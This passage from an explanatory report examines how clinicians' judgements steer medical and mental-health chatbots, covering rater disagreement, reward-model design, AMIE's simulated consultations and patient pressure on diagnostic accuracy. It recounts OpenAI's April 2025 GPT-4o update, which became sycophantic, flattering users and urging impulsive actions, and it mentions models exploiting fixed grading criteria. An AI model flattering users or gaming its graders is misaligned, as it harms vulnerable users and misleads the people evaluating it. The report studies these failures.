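In a more encouraging experiment, described in Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, physicians' diagnostic accuracy held steady even when an AI system gave wrong advice with a convincing explanation. Medical students deferred to the wrong advice more often. Experience seems to help in both this experiment and the mammogram study, but it was enough to keep accuracy steady only in this one. Developers who rely on students or junior staff to check answers will probably miss more errors.

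Missed errors are especially harmful when developers train on edited notes, because an unedited sentence looks like an approved one. Suppose a scribe omits a drug allergy from 100 notes and clinicians add it to 70. The other 30 notes then become examples of leaving the allergy out. Jeong and colleagues' filter cannot catch these omissions, because it examines only what clinicians changed.

A developer can estimate how much reviewers miss by having two clinicians independently check the same sample of drafts. If one finds a errors, the other finds b, and they have c in common, the estimated total is

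total errors = (a × b) / c

If two clinicians separately check the same outputs and find 40 and 30 errors, with 20 in common, the estimated total is 60 (40 × 30 ÷ 20). Together they found 50, which leaves about ten that neither found. The formula assumes that one clinician's chance of spotting an error doesn't depend on whether the other spotted it. Both are likely to miss a fluent, plausible error, so the real number of missed errors is probably higher.

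## When experts disagree about a good answer

Every form of expert steering depends on an expert's view of what a good answer is, and experts' views differ. ClinAlign's physicians disagreed on nearly half of their comparisons, and OpenAI's clinicians agreed on only 71% to 77% of answers about mental health. LEKIA avoids the problem by following a single expert. A developer who consults several experts needs to know why they disagree, because carelessness, missing information and differences of professional opinion need different remedies.

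### Three psychiatrists and 360 answers

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) measured how closely three psychiatrists agreed about chatbots' answers. The researchers wrote 90 messages from imaginary users, covering risks such as encouraging suicidal thoughts, going along with delusions or punishing behaviour linked to ADHD. The messages varied in how severe the problem was and how openly the user described it. One user with a drinking problem says only that an after-work routine has become more "elaborate", while another admits to drinking far more than before. Four models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet, each answered all 90 messages.

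The psychiatrists first spent 90 minutes together going through the rating scales, practising on spare examples and discussing their differences. Each then rated all 360 answers on eight factors, from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), without knowing which model had written each one.

Kappa suits yes-or-no verdicts. For scores on a scale, researchers often use the intraclass correlation (ICC), which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the answers:

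ICC = V_answers / (V_answers + V_raters + V_rest)

V_raters is the variance due to some raters being stricter than others overall. V_rest covers everything else, including carelessness and one rater's particular reaction to one answer. Suppose one psychiatrist scores three answers 3, 4 and 5, and another scores them 2, 3 and 4. They rank the answers identically, but the second is a point stricter. The variance between answers is 1, the variance between raters is 0.5 and V_rest is 0, so the ICC is 1 / 1.5, or 0.67.

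| Factor | ICC | Psychiatrist A's average | B's average | C's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy | 0.204 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Practical advice and encouragement | 0.274 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
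| Active listening | 0.295 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |
| All factors pooled | 0.269 | 4.19 | 3.76 | 3.64 |

Researchers conventionally call an ICC below 0.40 poor, and every value here is well below that. The pooled figure means only about 27% of the variation in scores reflects differences the psychiatrists agreed on. Averaging the three psychiatrists' scores is more reliable, but the ICCs for individual factors still range only from 0.22 to 0.56.

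A typical rating was about half a point away from the three psychiatrists' average. The distance was largest for answers to users with hallucinations (0.602) and suicidal thoughts (0.598), and smallest for ADHD (0.461). Jafari and colleagues emphasise that experts disagreed most where mistakes are most dangerous. That is plausible, but the gap between suicidal thoughts and ADHD is only 0.137 points on a five-point scale, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.024 to 0.256. If the researchers chose this pair of topics after seeing the results, the gap is even less certain than the interval suggests.

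### Three outlooks

After the rating, the researchers interviewed each psychiatrist for 45 to 60 minutes and found three different ways of judging an answer:

- Psychiatrist A asked first whether the answer could hurt someone. An answer that avoided active harm usually passed, even if it did little to help.
- Psychiatrist B asked whether the user would go on to seek help. A safe answer could still fail if it was so cold that the person would close the chat.
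- Psychiatrist C asked whether the answer suited the user's culture and circumstances. Because a model knows so little about these, C wanted it to say explicitly that it was an AI and not a professional.

Jafari and colleagues conclude that the psychiatrists disagreed on principle, not by mistake. They doubt that more training would help, because experts who discuss their ratings for long enough may converge on a group view and stop judging independently.

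### Is the disagreement really about principles?

On boundaries, psychiatrist C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 answers (92%). These included 163 of the 170 answers that psychiatrist A gave a 4, but C would have given about 157 of those 170 a 2 even if A's scores had been random.

C's scores also follow the wording of the rubric. It describes a 2 as "No disclaimer; oversteps into diagnosis or treatment plans", and a 4 as an answer that clearly states the model's role and recommends professional care when needed. An answer with no disclaimer that sensibly refers the user to a doctor fits neither description. A gave credit for the referral, while C penalised the missing disclaimer. Splitting the item into separate questions about disclaimers and overstepping would probably have removed much of this disagreement. The psychiatrists would still differ on whether an AI must always identify itself, but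 a developer can settle that once for the whole product.

Jafari and colleagues describe their harm scales in two conflicting ways, and another of their arguments depends on which is right. In the rubric that the psychiatrists saw on screen, 5 is the safest score, but in the discussion of the results, higher scores mean more harm. C gave the highest scores on both harm scales, so the researchers conclude that C found the answers more dangerous as well as less helpful, and they take this as a sign of a coherent outlook. If C followed the rubric, C rated the answers safer than the other two psychiatrists did, and the scores don't support the argument. The rubric's direction is far more plausible, because the other reading would mean that all three psychiatrists thought typical answers from these models came close to making death or irreversible harm likely. The ICCs are the same either way.

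The researchers also report Krippendorff's alpha, another measure of agreement corrected for chance:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha for boundaries is −0.203. The researchers interpret this as one psychiatrist systematically scoring high when others scored low. But a constant difference in strictness can also make alpha negative, and this explanation is more likely because the ICC for boundaries is slightly positive.

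The design has other limits. The average harm scores were between 3.9 and 4.8 out of 5, and when most answers are about equally good, the ICC is low even if raters differ by only a point. The study had only one psychiatrist per outlook, so nobody can separate the effect of the outlook from that of the person. No psychiatrist rated the same answer twice, so some of the disagreement may be inconsistency that the psychiatrists later explained as principle. They also judged single replies to invented messages, without the history a clinician would normally have.

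Overall, Jafari and colleagues make the modest claim that, in at least one carefully designed study, experts disagreed enough to make their averaged ratings untrustworthy. The evidence supports this claim, but it is much weaker on how much of the disagreement could be removed by asking better questions.

### What averaging hides

Developers often combine experts' scores by averaging them. Suppose two psychiatrists rate two replies to the woman who stopped her lithium:

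| Reply | Scores | Average | Spread (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bluntly tells her she may be becoming manic and must call her prescriber today | 5 and 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Vaguely suggests that she talk to someone about her medication | 3 and 3 | 3 | 0 |

One psychiatrist thinks the blunt reply could prevent a relapse, and the other thinks it will make her leave the chat. Both find the vague reply mediocre. If engineers train a reward model by minimising squared error, the loss for the blunt reply is

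(r − 5)² + (r − 1)²

which is smallest when the reward r is 3. The loss for the vague reply is also smallest at 3. The reward model therefore cannot tell a contested answer from a mediocre one, and training against it gives the chatbot no reason to prefer either.

Comparisons can also hide disagreement. If experts split evenly between two replies, the reward model learns to score the replies equally, just as it would if every expert had found them equally good and chosen at random.

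Averaging two experts' scores can also produce a judgment that neither of them made. When psychiatrist A gives an answer 4 for boundaries and psychiatrist C gives it 2, the average is 3, which in the rubric means that the answer has a partial disclaimer and is slightly too directive.

Jafari and colleagues argue that averaging is a policy choice, because it determines which mistakes a system makes and who suffers from them. Strict boundaries may drive away people who have no other support, while loose ones may leave users unsure what the chatbot can do for them. A developer who keeps the individual scores can at least choose a policy deliberately. For example, subtracting half the spread from the average would give the blunt reply a 2 and leave the vague one at 3. This cautious rule would be wrong if the psychiatrist who gave the blunt reply a 5 was right.

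### Disagreement between physicians in HealthBench

A much larger set of judgements suggests that missing information is one cause of disagreement. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed the roughly 61,000 physician grades that OpenAI had used to check its model grader on the consensus criteria. The 186 physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases, where a case is one answer judged against one criterion.

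Borgohain and Mariathas divided the variance in the yes-or-no grades into three parts:

| Source | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Which physician gave the grade | 2.4% |
| Which criterion the physician applied | 15.8% |
| Everything else, at the level of the case | 81.8% |

Few physicians were unusually strict or lenient overall, and removing the votes of the seven most unusual changed the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points. The researchers also found no clear effect when physicians judged cases in their own specialty, although they had to infer each physician's specialty from the cases that physician graded.

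The 81.8% combines disagreement between physicians with real differences in quality between answers. Borgohain and Mariathas treat it as noise in the physicians' judgement, but their calculation does not separate the two. The published totals allow a rough correction. Physicians marked criteria as met 77% of the time, so two physicians grading at random at that rate would agree in 64.6% of cases. They actually agreed in 77.5%, which gives a kappa of about 0.36. By this estimate, agreement between physicians accounts for about 36% of the variance in grades. The criterion explains 15.8%, so roughly another 20% reflects differences between answers that both physicians recognised. About 60% is disagreement that is not explained by some physicians being stricter overall.

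Physicians working with OpenAI had separately labelled some of the conversations by the kind of uncertainty they involved:

| Kind of uncertainty | Cases in which physicians disagreed | Odds compared with no uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.2% | – |
| Real medical ambiguity only | 13.4% | 1.01 |
| Missing context or unclear wording | 28.0% | 2.55 |

Odds are the chance of disagreeing divided by the chance of agreeing, so 28.0% corresponds to odds of 28/72, or 0.39. Physicians apparently agree quite well that a question is medically open and that an answer should say so. They disagree more when they don't know enough about the patient.

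However, these labels explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. The difference may also come partly from the criteria. Physicians disagreed most (30.0%) on criteria about whether an answer sought the right context. These criteria may be harder to judge, and OpenAI presumably applied them to conversations where context was missing.

Much of the remaining disagreement may arise because the same physician would grade a case differently a second time. No HealthBench physician graded the same case twice, but Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists re-examined breast biopsies with atypia, a borderline finding. The pathologists repeated their own earlier diagnosis only 53% of the time.

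### How far the two studies conflict

Who did the rating seems to matter a great deal in the study of psychiatrists but hardly at all in the study of physicians. This is partly because the 2.4% measures only how strict each physician was overall. A physician who is strict about disclaimers but lenient about harm, as psychiatrist C appears to have been, can look average. When Borgohain and Mariathas allowed for physicians differing in how strictly they applied each criterion, these differences accounted for about half of the 15.8% of variance previously attributed to the criteria. Stable differences between physicians, overall or on particular criteria, may therefore account for roughly a tenth of the variance, which is still a small share.

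The tasks also differed. A HealthBench physician answers yes or no to a fairly specific question, which leaves much less room for a personal standard than scoring empathy from 1 to 5. HealthBench also covers all of medicine, where physicians can often appeal to guidelines. Only two physicians graded each case in 94.1% of its cases, so the data rarely show whether a dissenter was alone or represented a sizeable minority.

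The two studies largely agree on missing context. Psychiatrist B told the interviewers that rating an answer meant imagining who would receive it, and that another rater might imagine someone else. Someone whose after-work routine has become more elaborate could be having an extra glass of wine or be at risk of dangerous withdrawal symptoms. Two psychiatrists with the same principles could reasonably score the same reply differently if they pictured different people.

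Researchers disagree mainly about what would reduce disagreement among experts. Jafari and colleagues expect it to persist because experts hold different values. Borgohain and Mariathas see filling information gaps as the most promising remedy, although they expect most disagreement to remain. Both could be right about different questions. More information about a patient could settle whether she needs urgent care, but not whether a chatbot should always call itself an AI.

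### Clearer questions and fuller cases

Clinicians can agree much more closely, even about suicide risk. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026), six experienced clinicians rated 90 simulated conversations of up to 20 turns, with three rating each one. They used a form with 30 specific items, such as whether the chatbot asked directly about suicidal thoughts. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.77, compared with 0.147 for the three psychiatrists' pooled ratings.

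The form is part of VERA-MH, a chatbot safety test developed by the mental health company Spring Health. In an earlier version, clinicians' ratings matched only 36% to 48% of the time, depending on the question, according to the *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025). A later paper, *VERA-MH* (2026), reports that narrower questions, answered in a set order, helped model graders and clinicians reach agreement of at least 0.77.

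This is encouraging, but the clinicians had several advantages besides a better form. All six worked for Spring Health, which also ran the study, and Bentley and colleagues acknowledge that a shared workplace culture may have raised agreement. The clinicians also trained together and received feedback after each batch of 30 conversations. The chatbots' behaviour varied widely, which made agreement easier. Clinicians rated 31% of it as best practice and 24% as potentially very harmful.

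In 27.5% of the disagreements between pairs of clinicians, one chose "best practice" and the other chose "high potential for harm". The form makes such splits likely because a single serious fault determines the whole rating. Two clinicians who differ on whether the chatbot gave a suitable crisis number can therefore give opposite ratings.

Evidence from outside medicine also suggests that clearer tasks would reduce disagreement. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) classified disagreements in general preference data and traced most of them to vague requests or differences in answer style. But none of these studies directly tests whether experts agree more when they are given fuller cases. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning experts to rate the same replies with or without a short patient history.

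### Training that keeps the disagreement

Developers can also train reward models on each expert's judgements separately. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) treats each person's reward as a weighted mixture of a few shared ones:

r_n = w_n1 × v₁ + w_n2 × v₂ + … + w_nK × v_K

Here v₁ to v_K are scores for an answer, and w_n1 to w_nK are person n's weights for those scores, which add up to 1. Suppose an answer scores 0.9 for avoiding harm and 0.2 for keeping the user engaged. A psychiatrist with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 would give it 0.76, while one with weights of 0.3 and 0.7 would give it 0.41. In practice, the training procedure learns both the scores and the weights from people's comparisons, and the scores may not have meanings this clear. The developer then selects a "jury" from these individual reward models.

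This approach works only if the developer has recorded who made each judgement. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) explains that the record can be as simple as a link between two judgements by the same person. A developer who stores only the majority's choice cannot recover this information later.

Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, train a set of reward models without needing to know who gave each preference. If 70% of people prefer answer A to answer B, the training aims for about 70% of the reward models to score A higher. They prove that a small set can represent a wide range of preferences.

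Another option is to train one reward model to predict both a score and a spread, so that the blunt and vague replies about lithium no longer look the same. But comparisons alone cannot determine the spread, because doubling every score and every spread leaves the predicted choices unchanged. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) proposes adding rough labels such as good, normal and bad to set the scale.

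Developers can also keep experts' disagreement in their tests. *Moving Beyond Medical Exams* (2025) describes a set of mental health questions that uses experts' scores to estimate the probability that each answer is preferred, so a model does not have to match a single correct choice.

There is little evidence that any of this improves care. The most relevant training experiment used lay raters. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate answers to prompts related to gender. They then trained seven models to be less toxic, handling disagreement in five ways:

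| Ratings used in training | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Every individual rating | −0.242 |
| The average | −0.229 |
| The majority's rating | −0.158 |
| One rater's rating | −0.146 |
| Only answers on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than majority voting, but it barely beat averaging. Using only unanimous answers did worst, probably in part because it discarded the roughly 85% of answers that raters scored differently. The experiment gives good reason to keep contested cases, but little reason to think that averaging does much harm. It measured only the models' toxicity, not how well they reflected different views, and its results may not apply to psychiatrists' disagreements about suicide risk.

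*Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) notes that few researchers have tried to train a model's answers to match the range of human values. Even a successful method leaves a practical problem in care, because the woman who stopped her lithium will receive one reply at a time. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) warns that methods designed to respect diversity can lose it if they end by selecting a single target. A model that answered 60% of users like her in psychiatrist A's style and 40% in C's would represent the experts faithfully, but the care each user received would depend on chance.

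### Arbitration and openly chosen policies

Another option is to have a further expert, often a senior one, settle the disagreement. In *Ask Before You Diagnose* (2026), two psychiatrists judged whether clinical notes contained enough information for a diagnosis, and a third decided the cases on which they differed. Some conditions need arbitration more often than others. When at least one of the two psychiatrists diagnosed moderate recurrent depression, both did 92.4% of the time, compared with 69.3% for paranoid schizophrenia and 62.8% for unspecified dementia.

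Letting an expert settle disagreements may change few labels. In the VERA-MH study, three raters judged each conversation, and Bentley and colleagues treated the one psychologist with a doctorate as the expert. The raters split two to one on 113 of 450 judgements, and the expert was outvoted in seven of those. Following the expert instead of the majority would therefore have changed fewer than 2% of the labels. This may not hold for raters who have not trained together.

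Jafari and colleagues object that arbitration assumes there is a correct answer. That assumption is often fair when a reply gives the wrong dose or misses a clear statement of suicidal intent. The assumption is much weaker when experts disagree about how warm or directive a chatbot should be, because the senior expert then only adds another opinion with more authority.

For such questions, Jafari and colleagues recommend that experts state their outlook before rating, and that developers disclose whose outlook shaped the product. They also recommend that developers report agreement separately for each factor and send the most contested kinds of conversation for human review. A crisis line could give more weight to experts whose approach suits emergencies, but developers of a general chatbot can't know in advance whether its next user will be in crisis. These proposals are sensible, but the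 researchers did not test them.

The dispute over disclaimers would be a good place to start. A developer could publish a rule that the model must identify itself as an AI whenever a user mentions suicidal thoughts, and ask every expert to apply it. The experts would then judge whether an answer follows the rule, which is much easier to agree on than whether the answer is good. Psychiatrists who think the rule is wrong could challenge it openly.

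## Whether models do as well without expert steering

Experts are expensive and often disagree, so a developer may reasonably ask whether a current model needs them. The evidence that models can manage without experts is fairly strong for medical knowledge, mixed for the quality of answers and weak for conduct with vulnerable people. To help the woman who stopped her lithium, a model has to know, for example, that stopping suddenly raises the risk of relapse. It also has to ask the right questions and give clear advice. If she replies that she has never felt better and wants no lecture, it has to stand by that advice without driving her away.

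Many studies address this only indirectly, because they compare general-purpose models with specialised ones. Engineers usually make a specialised model by training an existing one further on medical text, such as research articles, which doesn't require clinicians to judge anything. But general-purpose models may have had plenty of expert help. For example, more than 170 clinicians worked on ChatGPT's replies to people in distress. When a general-purpose model does better, that is evidence against the value of training on extra medical text, but not necessarily against the value of expert steering.

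### Medical knowledge

In 2023 researchers at Microsoft got GPT-4 to outscore Google's Med-PaLM 2 on medical exams without any medical training. Nori, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*, call their prompting method Medprompt. It has three steps:

- A program finds the five old exam questions most similar to the new one.
- It puts them in the prompt, along with worked reasoning that GPT-4 wrote earlier.
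- GPT-4 answers the new question five times, with the options in a different order each time, and the program takes the most common answer.

On MedQA, a set of 1,273 questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam, GPT-4 scored 90.2% with Medprompt and 81.4% with a simpler prompt. Med-PaLM 2 scored 86.5%.

Nori and colleagues also compared reasoning written by experts with reasoning written by the model. With five fixed examples and no repeated answering, GPT-4 scored 83.8% when the prompt contained reasoning that clinicians had written for Med-PaLM 2, and 86.9% when it contained GPT-4's own, a difference of about 40 correct answers. GPT-4's reasoning was longer and more detailed, so length as well as authorship may explain the gain. Experts had also contributed to GPT-4's version, because the program discarded any reasoning that didn't lead to the official answer, a filter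 that wouldn't work for open-ended replies.

In *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, Jeong, Mani and colleagues (2024) questioned whether training on extra medical text helps. They compared ten medical language models with the general models they were built from, so each pair differed only in the extra training. They chose the best prompt for each model separately and tested whether differences could be due to chance. On questions about clinical notes, with three examples in the prompt, the medical model did significantly better in 26.7% of comparisons and significantly worse in 56.7%. When the researchers fine-tuned both models in each pair for the test itself, the medical models scored an average of 1.6 percentage points higher than the general ones on textbook-style questions, but showed no reliable advantage on clinical notes.

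Other researchers had found clearer benefits from medical training. *Large Language Models in the Clinic* (2024) reports that medical models consistently beat Llama 2 models of the same size on clinical reasoning, although GPT-4 beat them all. The choice of prompt may explain part of the disagreement between studies. Jeong and colleagues show that medical training can look more useful than it is when researchers use one fixed prompt for every model and don't run statistical tests.

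These models are now old, and later general-purpose models need even less help with exams. Moëll, Sand Aronsson and Akbar (2025), in *Medical reasoning in LLMs*, gave DeepSeek R1 a short prompt with no worked examples, and it answered 93 of 100 MedQA questions correctly. A clinician on the team reviewed the seven errors. In one, about a patient with a blocked artery that threatened a limb, the model correctly identified the need for urgent surgery but skipped the anti-clotting drug heparin, which should have come first. Clinicians would want to know about such a mistake even when a model scores well.

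### Specialised and general-purpose models since 2025

Recent comparisons mostly favour the best general-purpose models, though specialised training can help a smaller model. *HealMed* (2026) tested models on medical questions in several languages. HuatuoGPT-o1-72B, a medical model, averaged 61.3%, ahead of general models of similar size such as Llama 3.3 (55.4%) and Qwen2.5 (47.3%), but Claude Sonnet 5, a general-purpose model, averaged about 72%. The medical model's lead over its peers may come partly from reasoning before it answers. When the general-purpose Qwen3-32B reasoned before answering, its average rose from 37.8% to 58.1% without any medical training.

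In psychiatry, specialised training seems to help more with recall than with planning. On *PsychiatryBench*, Google's medical model MedGemma averaged 78.5%, close to the 80.2% of Google's much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. MedGemma was particularly good at classifying specific disorders. It scored 81.7% on management plans and 87.7% on linked series of questions, where the leading general-purpose models reached about 96%.

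Smaller studies often find no clear difference between specialised and general models. In *CareMedEval dataset* (2025), which tests how well models appraise research articles, only one pair differed significantly. *NurseLLM* (2025) found that a nursing model was more accurate when built from a medical model (76%) than from ordinary Llama 3.1 (72%), but the test had 100 questions, so the gap is four answers.

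*ECG-LLM* (Ahrens, Haverkamp and Strodthoff, 2025), a study of electrocardiograms (ECGs), shows how much the result can depend on the test. The researchers used a language model to turn specialist literature into questions and answers, then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 on them. They also made a version that kept the original parameters but looked up passages in the same literature before answering. A cardiologist wrote 50 questions, 40 of them complex, and rated the answers.

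| Model | Multiple-choice questions checked by an expert | Median rank in the cardiologist's ratings, with ties |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, fine-tuned | 88.2% | 3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B with literature search | 86.5% | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 81.7% | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, unchanged | 81.5% | 3 |

The fine-tuned model did best on questions drawn from the literature that had supplied its training examples. But on the cardiologist's complex questions, the fine-tuned models gave more answers that were completely wrong than their base models did. The test was small, with one cardiologist and 50 questions, but a developer who had looked only at the multiple-choice scores would have picked the wrong model for difficult questions.

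Specialised training helps most clearly when a task depends on local rules that a general model has had no chance to learn. *Mapping Clinical Intent in Internet Hospitals* describes a model with only 0.1 billion parameters that learned to sort patients' requests from one hospital's own data. It did better than a medical model and a general model with 7 billion parameters, neither of which had seen those data. The researchers acknowledge that the comparison is uneven, but it is realistic because medical textbooks don't explain how a particular hospital routes requests for repeat prescriptions.

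### The quality of whole answers

The best-known evidence that physicians may have less to add when a model writes a complete answer comes from HealthBench. According to The Decoder, physicians could improve answers from September 2024 models by editing them, and physicians who wrote answers without a model's help scored lowest. By April 2025, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1 outscored the physicians without anyone editing their answers. This suggests that physicians' edits could add little by then, at least on this test.

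However, the test suits models better than physicians. OpenAI notes that doctors don't normally write chat-style answers to medical questions. GPT-4.1 scored both the physicians' answers and its own. Most criteria reward an answer for including something, so a physician who cuts a long answer down to its urgent advice may lose points for an edit that helps the patient.

When clinicians judge answers themselves, the results are mixed. *MedArena* (2026) let clinicians ask their own questions and choose between two models' answers. After 1,571 choices among 12 models, the top three were all general-purpose models from Google and OpenAI. Clinicians explained their choices by depth, detail and clarity more often than by accuracy, so their preferences reflect more than medical correctness. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), by contrast, experts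 gave the top rank to OpenEvidence, a specialised tool that searches the medical literature. Its advantage may come from the search rather than the underlying model.

General-purpose models still struggle with tasks that take many steps. *PhysicianBench* (2026) has models carry out clinical work in a simulated system of electronic patient records. GPT-5.5 did best, completing 46.3% of tasks on a single attempt, but it completed fewer than a third consistently across three attempts. These results don't show that expert steering would help, since the model may simply be bad at operating the software.

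### AMIE's simulated consultations

Google's AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) is the most ambitious attempt to replace expert examples with simulation. It interviews patients by text chat and suggests diagnoses. Tu, Palepu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI*, explain that recordings of real consultations were too few and too messy to cover the range of conditions they wanted. They therefore had the model practise on itself:

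- AMIE writes an imaginary patient's history for a given condition, using passages from a web search.
- One copy of AMIE plays the patient and another plays the doctor, while a third decides when the consultation is over.
- A fourth copy, which knows the true diagnosis, criticises the doctor's performance.
- The doctor starts again with the same patient and tries to act on the criticism. After two such revisions, the engineers add the consultation to the training data.

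Each round of AMIE's training used 11,686 simulated consultations covering 5,230 conditions. The newly trained model then produced the consultations for the next round. Experts had written only 320 items for its training: 191 pieces of exam reasoning, 64 long answers to health questions and 65 summaries of medical notes. AMIE also learned from 89,027 transcripts of real consultations, so it had many examples of how clinicians talk, though nobody had created them for training.

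Twenty primary care physicians and AMIE then separately interviewed actors playing 149 patients. Specialist physicians rated AMIE higher on 28 of 32 measures, including diagnostic accuracy. The primary care physicians weren't used to text chat, and AMIE's replies were much longer, so the comparison doesn't show that AMIE would do better in an ordinary clinic. It also doesn't show how much the simulated practice contributed. To check that, Tu and colleagues compared training consultations from before and after the criticism. The revised ones were rated better more often, but AMIE itself did the rating.

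Clinicians supplied the cases and the standard for this test. Two centres that run practical exams for medical students wrote most of the 149 cases, and the rest came from a British exam for physicians. The team took its rating scales from established ways of assessing doctors and refined them with clinicians and examiners. Twenty-three specialists did the rating.

Someone also had to tell the critic what a good consultation looks like. The instructions required empathy, no more than one or two questions at a time, and enough questions to find at least two likely diagnoses. They also barred the doctor from revealing that it was an AI. Psychiatrist C in Jafari and colleagues' study would surely have marked that down. Automating the criticism therefore didn't remove the value judgements. Tu and colleagues acknowledge that their ability to describe a good dialogue limited how far the simulated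 practice could improve the model.

Google has since dropped the medical fine-tuning. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 study in a Boston clinic that used a version of AMIE built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose model, "without any domain-specific fine-tuning". The team relied on prompts instead, which they revised after extensive feedback from clinical experts and more simulated consultations. With a better base model, they could do without specialised training, but experts still shaped the system through its instructions. Both AMIE studies left out psychiatric cases. The Boston study excluded patients with mental health complaints because nobody had validated the system for them.

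### Why high scores don't make experts unnecessary

Every result so far depends on experts at some point. Exam writers decided which MedQA answers are correct, HealthBench's physicians wrote the criteria on which models outscored physicians, and specialists judged AMIE. These studies suggest that a developer may need fewer experts to produce training material, but they can't show that a developer needs no experts at all, because measuring the models' performance still required them.

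Experts are still needed once tests exist. Existing tests are enough for settled facts, but they go out of date when treatment guidelines change, and models can learn to exploit fixed criteria, as Mahmoud and colleagues found. Developers also want to use models in situations that no existing test covers, where somebody has to decide what a good reply would be.

### Knowledge under pressure from the user

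A model can answer a question correctly on its own but get it wrong when a user pushes for a different answer. Zuo, Wan and Wang (2026), in *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, tested this by turning the 1,273 MedQA questions into conversations with a simulated patient. In one version, the patient described the case neutrally. In the other, the patient had settled on a plausible wrong answer and kept stressing whatever seemed to support it, though the conversation still included the contrary evidence.

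| Model | Neutral patient | Patient convinced of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.3% | 73.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 72.8% | 65.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.5% | 47.5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 64.0% | 25.0% |

The patient's insistence lowered every model's accuracy, and GPT-3.5 Turbo did no better than guessing among four options. Zuo and colleagues also report that more than a third of each model's errors matched the patient's belief. The fall in accuracy is much better evidence of the patient's influence than that threshold, which means little by itself because a model choosing at random among three wrong options would match the belief a third of the time.

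All these models are old, and the larger ones resisted better, so newer models may well do better. The most effective remedy, which also needed no clinicians, was to have a separate reasoning model read the finished conversation and make the diagnosis. This raised accuracy by about 10 to 39 percentage points for most models. Prompts that warned the model about biased patients helped only slightly and inconsistently. But a second model that picks the right diagnosis solves only part of the problem in mental health care, where the chatbot must also tell a person something unwelcome in a way they can accept.

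### The April 2025 sycophancy episode

Users' approval can be a poor replacement for experts' judgement, even though it is free and plentiful. OpenAI saw this in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

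The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check. A simple version of the arithmetic shows how that can happen. If s is a reply's score on the developer's other rewards, u is its score for user approval and w is the weight on approval, then

reward = (1 − w) × s + w × u

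Suppose a reply that warns the woman about mania has s = 0.8 and u = 0.3, while one that congratulates her has s = 0.4 and u = 0.9. With w = 0.2, the warning earns 0.70 and the congratulations 0.50. With w = 0.5, the warning earns 0.55 and the congratulations 0.65. The preferred reply changes once w passes 0.4, even though both replies and all their scores have stayed the same. (These numbers are invented, and OpenAI has not published its weights.)

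OpenAI's checks before release missed the model's sycophancy. Its automated tests of behaviour generally looked good, but none of those it used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. A trial with a small number of users also went well, which isn't surprising, since it relied partly on the same thumbs-up ratings that had helped to cause the problem. Some of the company's expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but several were more worried about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI went with the favourable results over the testers' impressions and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

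The testers in this episode were experienced model designers at OpenAI, not clinicians. The episode is therefore good evidence that developers should take careful human judgement seriously when it conflicts with approval ratings, but it doesn't show that a psychiatrist would have judged better. A psychiatrist might plausibly have been quicker than a designer listening for tone to recognise the danger of encouraging someone's impulsive plans, but nobody tested this. User feedback was also useful, because it helped OpenAI recognise the problem within days of the release.

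OpenAI said in an earlier statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Such feedback is especially misleading in care, where harm may appear only weeks later. OpenAI has since promised to block a release over behaviour such as sycophancy, even if the only evidence is testers' impressions.

### Experiments that change only the source of the judgement

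To find out what clinicians add, researchers could train copies of one model on the same number of judgements about the same answers, varying only whether clinicians, lay people or another model made them. No study found so far does this for medicine or mental health care, though several come close in some respects.

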